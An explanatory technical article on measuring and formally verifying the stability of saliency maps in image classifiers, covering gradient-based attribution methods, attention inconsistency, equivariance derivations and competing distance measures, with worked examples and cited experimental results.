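# Verifying the Stability of Saliency Maps: Measuring and Bounding Unexpected Change

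## What is a saliency map, and why check that it stays stable?

A saliency map is an image or vector that scores each input feature of a neural network by its influence on one of the network's outputs. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to catch errors that accuracy figures don't show. In a much-cited example, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. Munakata, Urban and colleagues argue in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* that safety-critical systems should not accept a classification made on such a basis, even when the label is right.

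That use depends on the map being fairly stable. Suppose a change too faint to see leaves the label the same but moves the heatmap from the animal to the grass behind it. An engineer who saw only one of the two maps would accept or reject the classifier depending on which one it was. Researchers have been producing such pairs of images since 2017. Verification is harder, because it aims to prove that no such pair exists for a given network, image and range of changes, or else to find one.

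### From class scores to a map

A classifier takes an input $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes $K$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The gradient of a score with respect to the input is the vector of its partial derivatives,

$$\nabla f_j(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_n}\right),$$

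and its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score for class $j$ rises when feature $i$ alone goes up slightly. An entry of 4 means that adding 0.001 to the feature adds about 0.004 to the score. The plainest saliency map is this vector, often without its signs and rescaled for display. There is one map for each class, though people mostly look at the map for the predicted one.

Any procedure that produces such scores is an attribution method, and two others recur in this literature. The plain gradient has a known weakness. Where a score has leveled off, its gradient is close to zero, even for the features that drove the score up in the first place. Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input. In the definition that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give,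 feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f_j(x - \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) say in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the usual number of copies is between 10 and 50.

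### Two neurons and four regions

Many classifiers use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, at each neuron. The neuron is on when its input $z$ is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are on for that input, and all inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each neuron either always passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero, so the network is a single linear function. The gradient map is therefore constant within the region and can change only when the input crosses into another one.

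A worked example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang uses a network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs and a first layer of two neurons, $z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and its score for the first class works out to $y_1 = z_1 + 3z_2$. The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_2$ divide the input plane into four wedges.

| Neurons on | Where | Score $y_1$ | Gradient |
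|---|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 > \lvert x_2\rvert$ | $4x_1 - 2x_2$ | $(4, -2)$ |
| only $z_1$ | $x_2 > \lvert x_1\rvert$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| only $z_2$ | $x_2 < -\lvert x_1\rvert$ | $3x_1 - 3x_2$ | $(3, -3)$ |
| neither | $x_1 < -\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The inputs $(1, 0.99)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ lie on either side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. The score is 2.02 at the first and 2.01 at the second. The other class score is about −4 at both points, so the label stays the same by a wide margin. The map, however, changes from $(4, -2)$ to $(1, 1)$. In the first map, $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$ and affects the score in the opposite direction; in the second, they matter equally and affect it in the same direction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general point that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, while the attribution is piecewise constant.

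Integrated gradients does not prevent the jump in this example. With the origin as baseline, the straight path to each point stays inside one wedge, so the attributions are $(4, -1.98)$ and $(1, 1.01)$. SmoothGrad replaces the jump with a gradual change. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about half the noisy copies of each point fall on each side of the line, so the averaged gradients are roughly $(2.58, -0.58)$ and $(2.42, -0.42)$. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such jumps, but their gradients can still change very quickly where the score surface bends sharply.

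### What a proof adds to a test

A verification claim covers every input in a set, usually an infinite one, whereas a test checks one input at a time. In the two-neuron network, one such claim is that the map stays at $(4, -2)$ for every input within 0.01 of $(1, 0.97)$ in each coordinate. The smallest value of $x_1 - x_2$ in that square is $0.99 - 0.98 = 0.01$, and the smallest value of $x_1 + x_2$ is $0.99 + 0.96 = 1.95$. These bounds show that both neurons stay on throughout the square, which proves the claim for every point in it.

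If we widen the square to 0.02, the claim is false, because the corner $(0.98, 0.99)$ lies across the line. The region across the line is only 1/32 of the square, so ten inputs drawn at random would all miss it about 73 percent of the time, and the tester would report a stable map. In an image with tens of thousands of pixel values, such a region can be a far smaller share of the inputs being checked, which makes random testing much less likely to find it.

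Kwiatkowska and Zhang set out two standards for a verification algorithm. It is *sound* if the property holds whenever the algorithm returns "true". It is *complete* if it also never returns "unknown" and if "false" always means that a real violation exists. Completeness takes more computation, so many practical methods give it up and replace the exact range of a quantity with a wider range that is quicker to compute. On the smaller square above, the true minimum of the score $y_1$ is 2.00. Bounding $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately and then adding the bounds gives a minimum of 1.98, because this method allows both neurons to take their lowest values together, which no single input permits. If the property to verify is that the score always stays above 1.99, the method has to return "unknown" even though the property holds. The method is still sound, because any property it certifies is true. *Robust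 Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) describes its own bounds on input gradients as sound but not complete.

A successful verification run produces a certificate, which is either a proof that a property holds over a whole set of inputs or a statistical guarantee that it does, with a stated probability of error. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) issue statistical certificates for individual pixels of a map in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, with an error probability that the user sets in advance.

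Most verification work on neural networks has concerned the label. Its central property, classification robustness, requires the predicted label to stay the same for every perturbation in a stated range. For small arbitrary changes, the usual formal statement is

$$\forall x' \in B_p(x, \varepsilon):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y,$$

where $B_p(x, \varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $y$ is the label. With the distance $p = \infty$, for example, each pixel value may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. Munakata and colleagues are interested in changes that cameras and lighting cause, such as brightness and translation. They write $g(\theta, x)$ for the image after a change with parameters $\theta$ and require

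$$\forall \theta \in \eta:\quad \mathrm{label}\big(g(\theta, x)\big) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

for a range of parameters $\eta$. A darkening, for instance, subtracts one number $\beta$ from every pixel and cuts off at zero. The range is then a single interval, although the images it covers may differ from the original in every pixel.

Neither formula includes the saliency map. In one example, Munakata and colleagues gradually change the brightness of a handwritten "8" from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The label stays correct throughout, so a verifier of classification robustness would certify the whole brightness range, even though the saliency map degrades until it no longer picks out the digit.

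### Two meanings of "attention"

Munakata and colleagues call the corresponding property of maps "attention robustness". By attention they mean saliency, the concentration of a map on certain pixels, and they add a footnote to prevent confusion with attention in transformers, which has become more likely since. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each attention head computes a set of non-negative weights that sum to one for every token, and uses these attention weights to mix in information from other tokens.

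A network computes attention weights while producing its output, separately in every head and layer, and the weights aren't tied to a particular class. A gradient map comes from differentiating one chosen output afterward. Some attribution methods build maps from attention weights, for instance by combining them across layers, which makes the terminology ambiguous. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, studied both kinds of map and found that training methods which stabilize gradient maps often fail to stabilize maps built from ordinary attention weights, and can make them less stable.

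Benchmarks also suggest that a stability result for one kind of map on one architecture carries over to very little else. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scores attribution methods by the largest change that small input noise causes in the map, so a lower score means a more stable map. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a method that chains attention weights through the layers scores 0.090, partly because its maps are nearly flat. Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps, scores 17.18 on the same transformer but 0.19 on a convolutional network.

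### Maps that change while the label stays

The evidence that saliency maps are fragile goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They searched for altered images that a person could not tell from the original and that kept the predicted label, but whose saliency maps differed as much as possible. Their main experiment used SqueezeNet, a compact network, and 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled images. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. They measured the change by the rank correlation between the old and new scores of all features, and by the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

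Even random noise had a large effect on the second measure. When they moved each pixel randomly up or down by 8 units, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the two top-1,000 sets overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for all three methods. Networks of this kind take images of roughly fifty thousand pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2 percent of their top 1,000. An overlap approaching 30 percent is far above chance, but too low for the maps to reliably identify particular pixels. Perturbations found by search changed the maps much more on both measures, without changing any label or significantly affecting the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most stable of the three methods.

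In their appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. They also found that the top-1,000 overlap matched what people see less well than a third measure, how far the map's center of mass moved. Two maps with an overlap of 30 percent can therefore look much the same, apart from different speckle. The searched perturbations did move the center, in some of the printed examples to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant.

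Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the change can be directed towards a chosen target map. For example, they could alter a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat picture. They tested six attribution methods on the network VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each, and measured the results by structural similarity (which compares local patterns in two images), Pearson correlation and mean squared error. On all three measures, the new maps came close to their targets, while the altered photographs stayed close to the originals. The classification never changed. The network's outputs also stayed close to their original values, which is a much stricter condition, with a median change in the output vector of the order of $10^{-3}$. Gradient maps on three other architectures gave comparable results. SmoothGrad was considerably harder to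 manipulate than the plain gradient, as the two-neuron example would suggest.

In their survey of earlier work, Wicker and colleagues note that people who can alter a network's weights, and not just its inputs, can also corrupt its saliency maps for many inputs at once while the network stays accurate.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their results don't show that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the score's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the two gradients differ because the network's sensitivity differs, even though the images are nearly identical. This seems right for the plain gradient, which is defined as a local sensitivity. But someone who wants to know which part of the image the decision depends on still gets two incompatible answers. Because the maps depend on both the network and the attribution method, a stability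 certificate applies to the two together and may not hold if either changes.

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are old networks, but the fragility persists in newer ones, to a degree that depends heavily on the network and how it was trained. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) reports a new run of the targeted experiment on 100 ImageNet pairs with VGG-16. In its printed example, the network's raw scores stay steady, but only the proposed method's map still highlights the goldfish in the picture, while the competing methods' maps lose it.

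Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the stability of gradient maps in newer architectures. They searched for the small change to each image that rotates its gradient map the most, with a penalty for any change in the predicted log-probabilities. They scaled the original and changed maps to length one, so the distance between them cannot exceed 2. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average distance was 0.61 for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 0.11 for the transformer ViT-B/16. If we ignore the penalty, these distances correspond to rotations of about 35 and 6 degrees. The ResNet value has a spread of 0.5, nearly as large as the average, so the average conceals large differences between images.

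The same ResNet-50 architecture scored 0.10 when trained with a better learning rate, and its accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent. A third variant, with its ReLUs replaced by smoother functions after training, scored a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy was 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. A network or method that has stopped responding to the image can easily have low sensitivity. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) shows this for a detector of AI-generated pictures by including constant maps as controls. Under slight input noise, these maps score exactly 0 on a sensitivity measure, while three gradient-based methods score 0.91 to 1.09.

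Figures for full ImageNet come from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They applied 50 random perturbations to each of 100 validation images and divided the relative change in the map $e$ by the relative change in the input,

$$\frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert_2 \,/\, \lVert e_x\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \,/\, \lVert x\rVert_2},$$

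keeping the largest ratio found. A value of 20 means that the map changed, in proportion to its size, 20 times as much as the image did.

| Network | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

No network has a ratio near 1 for either method, and averaging over noisy copies clearly improves the ratio on only two of the six. The formula does not require the predicted label to stay the same, so these ratios describe how unstable the maps are but cannot by themselves show that a map changed while the label stayed the same. Myana and colleagues also promote a competing method, whose ratios lie between 0.8 and 4.9. Still, the ratio is a fairer comparison than the absolute distances they also report, because it does not depend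 on the scale of the map, while a method can reduce the distances simply by producing smaller numbers.

All of these figures come from sampling or search, so each is a lower limit on the worst case, and a longer search might have found a larger change. If a search finds nothing, there could still be a large change at an input it did not check, and ruling that out would take a certificate. The experiments also simplify by comparing the new map directly with the old one, which is reasonable for noise too faint to see. But if the subject of a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, the map should move too. Munakata and colleagues therefore measure what they call attention inconsistency, the distance between the actual map and the one that should appear after the change.

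## How should the map change when the input changes?

To define attention inconsistency, Munakata and colleagues pair the image change $g(\theta, x)$ with a second function, $\tilde g$, which acts on maps. If $m$ is the map of the original image, then $\tilde g(\theta, m)$ is the expected map, the one that should appear if the network still uses the same evidence. They measure how far the actual map is from it for each class and add up the distances:

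$$\mathrm{ai}(x;\theta) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{dist}\Big(\mathrm{map}_j\big(g(\theta, x)\big),\; \tilde g\big(\theta, \mathrm{map}_j(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{map}_j(x)$ is the gradient of the score for class $j$, optionally followed by an image-processing step such as taking absolute values or averaging over 3 × 3 blocks. The function dist can be any distance between two images. The 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference paper give the same definition.

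A row of five pixels shows why $\tilde g$ is needed. Suppose the map is $(0, 4, -2, 0, 0)$, the picture moves one pixel to the right, and the new map is $(0, 0, 4, -2, 0)$. The map has moved exactly as the picture did, but the Euclidean distance between the two maps is about 7.5, larger than the norm of either map. If $\tilde g$ moves the old map one pixel to the right before the comparison, the distance is zero.

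The sum runs over all classes, including those the network doesn't predict. For a handwritten "8", the map for each of the other nine digits counts as much as the map for "8", so attention inconsistency can be large even when the one map people look at hasn't changed.

Munakata and colleagues state $\tilde g$ for two changes. A change of brightness should leave the map as it is, and a translation should move the map along with the image. Their experiments also include a patch, which adds $\theta$ to every pixel in a fixed rectangle and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. They don't say how the patch should alter the map. Their algorithm distinguishes only between maps that should stay and maps that should move, and a patch in a fixed place moves nothing, so they most likely intend the map to stay. The missing rule affects two of the three combinations of changes in their experiments.

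### Deriving the rules from a constant score

The rules for brightness and translation are plausible, but Munakata and colleagues present them as expectations and don't derive them. A derivation is possible if one assumes that the change has no effect on the score. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove the central step. Let $T$ be an invertible matrix that transforms the image, and suppose that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for $x$ and for all images near it. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives $T^{\top}\nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$, and therefore

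$$\nabla f(Tx) = T^{-\top}\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $T^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $T$, transposed.

Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels, with pixels that leave one side coming back on the other, only reorders the entries of $x$. The inverse of a reordering equals its transpose, so $T^{-\top} = T$ and the map moves exactly as the image does. The same holds for mirror images and quarter turns.

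The same argument works for adding a constant $\beta$ to every pixel, even though this is not multiplication by a matrix. If $f(x + \beta\mathbf{1}) = f(x)$ for all images near $x$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, then differentiating both sides gives the brightness rule, $\nabla f(x + \beta\mathbf{1}) = \nabla f(x)$.

A contrast change that multiplies every pixel by $c$ has $T = cI$, so the gradient is multiplied by $1/c$. For example, the score $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)/(x_1 + x_2)$ depends only on the ratio of two pixels. Its value is 0.5 at both $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$, but its gradient halves from $(0.125, -0.375)$ to $(0.0625, -0.1875)$. This happens because a small step of fixed size changes the ratio half as much when both pixels are twice as large.

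Applying the brightness rule to contrast would therefore give a false alarm. Halving the contrast doubles the gradient of a perfectly invariant score, so the distance between the new and old gradients equals the length of the old one. Scaling every map to length one before the comparison removes the problem, so the right $\tilde g$ depends on how the maps are processed as well as on how the image changes.

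How the map should change also depends on the attribution method. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, feature by feature. The factor $c$ in the input then cancels the $1/c$ in the gradient, so the contrast change doesn't change the map. But a brightness change now adds $\beta\nabla f(x)$ to it.

### Lost pixels and fractional shifts

The derivation assumes that the change can be undone, but real changes to images often can't be. Darkening, for example, cuts pixel values off at zero. If we repeat the differentiation with this cut-off, the new gradient must equal the old one at pixels that stay above zero. At pixels that reach zero, a constant score requires the *old* gradient to have been zero, because darkening erases their original values, but the new gradient can take any value.

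The derivation works for a uniform shift in brightness, but darkening or brightening the MNIST digits in the paper's experiments is closer to reducing their contrast. Each digit is a bright stroke on a background of zeros. Darkening the image lowers the stroke but leaves the background at 0, and brightening it raises the background but leaves a fully white stroke at 1, so both reduce the difference between the two. It may still be sensible to require that the map stay the same for such images, but a constant score no longer implies that it should.

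Translation has a similar problem at the border. Munakata and colleagues fill the empty edge with zeros instead of wrapping the picture around. The pixels that leave the frame are lost, and the derivation does not determine the map on the new ones. This can matter even for a digit with a wide blank margin, where the lost pixels were all zero, because a gradient measures what would happen if a pixel became brighter and can be large at a blank pixel.

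Shifts by part of a pixel cause a different problem. In their appendix, Munakata and colleagues encode such a shift by making each new pixel a weighted average of two neighboring old ones, and they build the expected map with the same encoding. This blending is not a reordering, so $T^{-\top}$ no longer equals $T$. For example, if three pixels wrap around and shift half a pixel to the right, blending turns a map of $(1, 0, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, while the inverse-transpose rule gives $(1, 1, -1)$. Even a score that was exactly constant under this shift would produce an inconsistency of about 1.2, more than the length of the original map. In an image with many pixels, the size of the effect will depend on how much fine detail the map contains, and gradient maps tend to contain a lot.

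Whether the map should stay the same when a patch is added depends on how opaque the patch is and what it covers. A faint patch is a brightness shift confined to a rectangle, so the brightness argument applies unchanged. An opaque patch erases the pixels underneath, so the score can stay constant for all images near $x$ only if the network was not using those pixels. In that case, the map outside the patch should stay the same. If the network did use them, we have no derivation showing that the map should stay the same, and it would be odd to require it to keep highlighting a part of the picture that is no longer visible.

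### A constant label is a weaker condition

The derivation requires the score to stay the same, but classification robustness guarantees only that the label does. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each neuron), doubling every pixel doubles every score, so the label can't change. The activation pattern can't change either, so the gradient stays the same instead of halving. In the two-neuron network above, for example, the first class score is 3 at $(1, 0.5)$ and 6 at $(2, 1)$, and its gradient is $(4, -2)$ at both points.

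Both behaviors fit a slightly more general rule. If the change turns the score $s$ into $\varphi(s)$ for all images near $x$, the same differentiation gives

$$\nabla f(Tx) = \varphi'\big(f(x)\big)\, T^{-\top}\,\nabla f(x).$$

When doubling the input doubles the score, $\varphi'$ is 2 and $T^{-\top}$ contributes a factor of ½, so the two cancel. The map's pattern is still predictable, and only its overall strength depends on how the score responds. If we know only that one score remains the highest, we have no such formula.

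Anyone can check the assumption that brightness doesn't affect the score by summing the entries of the gradient at the original image. This sum is the rate at which the score rises as every pixel gets brighter, so it must be zero if the score doesn't respond to brightness. The two-neuron gradient $(4, -2)$ sums to 2, so adding 0.1 to both inputs raises the score by 0.2, although the map stays at $(4, -2)$. A constant score is sufficient for the brightness rule under the conditions above, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

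The score can't be invariant to arbitrary noise, because a score that stayed constant under every small change would have a gradient of zero and the map would be blank. The 2026 measurements by Myana and colleagues and by Mehrpanah and colleagues, described earlier, compare the new map directly with the old one, so they implicitly take $\tilde g$ to be the identity. That choice has to be justified by requiring smoothness, meaning that the score surface should be nearly flat or evenly sloped over such short distances, because it doesn't follow from invariance.

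Even a nearly constant score may not guarantee that the gradient changes as expected. Suppose a shifted image receives the same score as the original except for an error of $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$. The error never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10, so it can change the gradient's $x_1$ component by as much as 10.

Crabbé and van der Schaar observed a loss of this kind in trained networks. Their equivariance score averages the similarity between actual and expected maps over all transformations in a finite set $G$:

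$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} \cos\big(e(Tx),\, T e(x)\big),$$

where $e$ is the attribution method and a score of 1 means that every map moved exactly as the image did. The cosine compares only the directions of two maps, so it ignores changes in overall strength. For networks that were invariant by design, such as a convolutional classifier of clothing images under wraparound shifts, the methods that failed were those with randomly drawn baselines. This agrees with another of their theorems: integrated gradients follows a reordering of the pixels if the baseline itself looks the same after the reordering, as an all-black image does.

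Crabbé and van der Schaar then relaxed the design by replacing the averaging step at the end of the network with one that keeps track of position. They trained the new network on shifted images so that it would learn invariance instead. The network became almost invariant, but the maps followed the shifts much less closely. In image classifiers built with a strong bias towards invariance under rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar still expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to score highly, but their lemma doesn't support that expectation for the plain gradient. The gradient may correctly reflect small ripples in the score, in which case the problem is the network's sensitivity, not the attribution method.

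### From a training target to a measurement

The formula for attention inconsistency goes back to a method for training better classifiers. In *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019) observed that people who look for sunglasses in a photograph look at the face, whether or not the photograph is mirrored. They wanted a network to be consistent in the same way, which they expressed as $T(g(I)) = g(T(I))$, where $I$ is the image and $g$, unlike above, computes the map. An ordinary ResNet-50 did not meet this condition under mirroring, even after training on mirrored images.

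Guo and colleagues therefore fed each image and its transformed copy through the same network and added the squared difference between the expected and actual maps to the training loss. On photographs of people labeled with 14 attributes, this extra term reduced the measured inconsistency from 93.23 to 2.85 under mirroring and from 64.34 to 0.74 under rescaling. Part of the drop could come from smaller values in the maps, because the measure isn't normalized. Smaller values are less likely to explain the gain in classification. Mean average precision was 83.4 percent for the plain network, 84.2 percent with mirrored training images, and 86.3 percent with the consistency term for mirroring. The term added almost nothing for translation, which Guo and colleagues attribute to convolutional networks already handling shifts well.

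Munakata and colleagues say that their definition coincides with this one when dist is the Euclidean distance, but the maps are different. Guo and colleagues used class activation maps, weighted sums of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, which are only 7 × 7 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Gradients have one entry per input value and are much more prone to fine-grained changes. The earlier results show that a network can learn to keep coarse maps consistent, but its gradients may still be inconsistent.

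Brightness was not among the changes that Guo and colleagues studied. The best-known argument about it comes from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, who proposed a requirement called input invariance: a transformation that does not affect the model should not affect the map either. To test it, they took a network trained on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, but its first-layer biases compensated exactly for the shift:

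$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m,$$

where $m$ is the constant added to the input. Every neuron then has the same activity in both networks, so all the outputs agree.

The plain gradient was necessarily identical for the two networks, but the product of gradient and input differed. For instance, a pixel with a gradient of 2 has the value 0.8 in the first network and −0.2 in the second, so it contributes 1.6 in the first and −0.4 in the second. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was the zero vector, which is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was black in both encodings, but adding a checkerboard pattern to every image made them disagree again. SmoothGrad behaved like the method it averaged.

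This experiment supports the brightness rule less strongly than is sometimes assumed. Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks, the second of which they had adjusted to cancel the shift. Munakata and colleagues give one network a brighter or darker picture, with nothing to cancel the change, so the score may change too, depending on how the network was trained. The 2017 result shows which attribution methods introduce a change of their own when the network's computation is identical, but not that a gradient should stay the same when the computation differs.

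Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, propose a later metric that also measures whether maps change when the prediction does. They define *consistency* as the structural similarity of the two maps when an image changes but the predicted class does not. They undo shifts, rotations and mirroring before comparing the maps, but compare them directly after changes in color, blur or brightness. *Sensitivity* is one minus the similarity of the maps when the prediction does change, either because the image is different or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity. A method that always returned the same uniform map would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and therefore a score of 0.

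Daroya and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on eight kinds of network and five datasets, after training the networks with the transformations in question. The overall scores were close, ranging from 54.6 to 64.7 out of 100. Grad-CAM, a coarse method based on internal feature maps, scored highest at 64.7, compared with 61.3 for integrated gradients and 57.9 for SmoothGrad. However, it scored only 44.0 on bird species with a ResNet-50.

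Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad highlighted areas are too crude for such fine distinctions. The metric may also be partly responsible. If a network told two species apart by beak shape, a map could rightly highlight the beak for both. The prediction would change but the map would not, which lowers the sensitivity. The consistency half has a similar weakness because it requires only a constant label, so the problem described above applies to it too.

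### Inputs without an expected map

Some inputs have no natural $\tilde g$. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data from their framework because it lacks the structure of an image or a time series. In a table of loan applicants, for example, adding 1,000 to every column alters income, age and number of children in ways that should affect the decision, unlike a change of lighting in an image. A change of units is one exception. If a column switches from dollars to cents and the network is adjusted accordingly, that column's gradient entry should fall by a factor of 100.

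Text is only slightly easier. Crabbé and van der Schaar include film reviews, but they use a model that ignores word order, so each word's score can move with it when the words are reordered. A model that uses word order should react to reordering, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are different claims. A paraphrase preserves the meaning but may change the number of words, and there is no obvious way to transfer one word's score to a four-word phrase. Photographs can raise the same problem, because moving the camera around an object reveals surfaces that the old map didn't score.

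A more basic objection, which applies even where $\tilde g$ is easy to write down, is that the map may change because the evidence has changed. If a fence post hides a dog's head, a good classifier should rely on the legs and tail instead. The map then changes while the label stays the same, which attention inconsistency counts as a failure. Daroya and colleagues accept a changed map only when the prediction changes too, so their consistency score would also penalize this change.

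Extreme darkening shows that the problem can be unavoidable. With pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 turns every picture black. The network then has a single map $a$ per class for all of them, while the expected maps are still those of the original images. Take two images with original maps $m$ and $m'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert a - m\rVert + \lVert a - m'\rVert \;\geq\; \lVert m - m'\rVert,$$

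so at least one of the two must have an inconsistency of half the distance between $m$ and $m'$ or more. No training method can avoid this.

Munakata and colleagues would probably reply that a high value is desirable here. They introduced the measure partly because of cases like the handwritten "8" described earlier, which kept its correct label while its map degraded. They also observe, without giving a rate, that a change that badly disrupts the map is more likely to cause an error when combined with a second change. A high value does usefully warn an engineer that the network no longer relies on the original evidence. But it doesn't show whether the network has lost track of evidence that is still there or has responded properly to its disappearance.

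The choice of darkening range can help separate expected from unexpected changes in the map, to some extent. If the faintest stroke that matters in a digit has a value of 0.3, darkening the image by less than 0.3 leaves some of that stroke visible, so a map that collapses within this range is hard to justify. Setting the range this way still requires someone to decide which strokes matter.

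## How much change is too much?

Attention inconsistency is a number, so a verifier needs a limit to compare it with. Munakata and colleagues call this limit the tolerance δ. A range of perturbation parameters $\eta$ satisfies *attention robustness* for an image $x$ if

$$\forall \theta \in \eta:\quad \mathrm{ai}(x;\theta) \le \delta.$$

They also define an opposite property, *inconsistency robustness*, which requires $\mathrm{ai}(x;\theta) > \delta$ for every $\theta$ in the range. The two are not negations of each other. If the map stays consistent under slight darkening but not under strong darkening, a range that covers both satisfies neither property. The verification problem is to divide the parameter space into regions that satisfy one or the other.

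The reverse problem starts from δ and asks for the largest range that it allows. For a single parameter, such as the amount of darkening $\beta$, the answer is

$$\beta^*(\delta) = \sup\{\,b : \mathrm{ai}(x;\beta) \le \delta \ \text{ for all } \beta \in [0,b]\,\}.$$

In the two-neuron network, suppose we start from the input $(1, 0.5)$, raise its second entry by $\theta$, and consider only the map for the first class. The map stays at $(4, -2)$ until $\theta$ reaches 0.5 and then jumps to $(1, 1)$, a distance of about 4.24. Any δ below 4.24 therefore allows an increase of up to 0.5, and any larger δ allows every increase. The exact value of δ hardly matters here, but it can matter a lot in a larger network, where the map goes through many smaller jumps.

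With two or more parameters there may be no single largest range, because a thinner patch may allow a bigger change in brightness. Munakata and colleagues therefore look for the "outermost boundary". Starting from the original image, they move outward through parameter values that stay within the tolerance, and they collect the regions on the boundary that includes the farthest point they can reach. The inconsistency can still exceed δ in enclaves inside this boundary, so finding it does not certify everything within it.

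In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong bound the largest change in the map under any small noise of size up to $\varepsilon$. They note that the result converts directly into the largest $\varepsilon$ that keeps the change below a given limit. Publishing the bound instead of a yes-or-no verdict lets readers apply their own tolerance, though they still have to know whether a bound of, say, 2.9 is large or small.

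### Measures that disagree

How much change is too much depends first on how one measures the distance between two maps. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in all features. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the mean squared error is its square divided by the number of features. The experiments described earlier also used cosine similarity, rank correlation, structural similarity (SSIM) and top-k overlap, which is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two maps have in common.

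Two small examples are enough to make these measures contradict one another.

| Measure | $(1.00, 0.99) \to (0.99, 1.00)$ | $(1, 0.5) \to (10, 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.02 | 13.5 |
| L2 distance | 0.014 | 10.06 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0001 | 50.6 |
| Largest change in one feature | 0.01 | 9 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top feature | 0% | 100% |
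| SSIM | above 0.99 | 0.04 |

The SSIM row uses the formula that Daroya and colleagues give, but applies it to the raw numbers, whereas they apply it to maps with values between 0 and 1. In the first example, the distances are tiny but the top feature changes. In the second, the distances are large, although every feature keeps its relative importance. Someone who uses the map to find the most important pixel will care about the first change but not the second.

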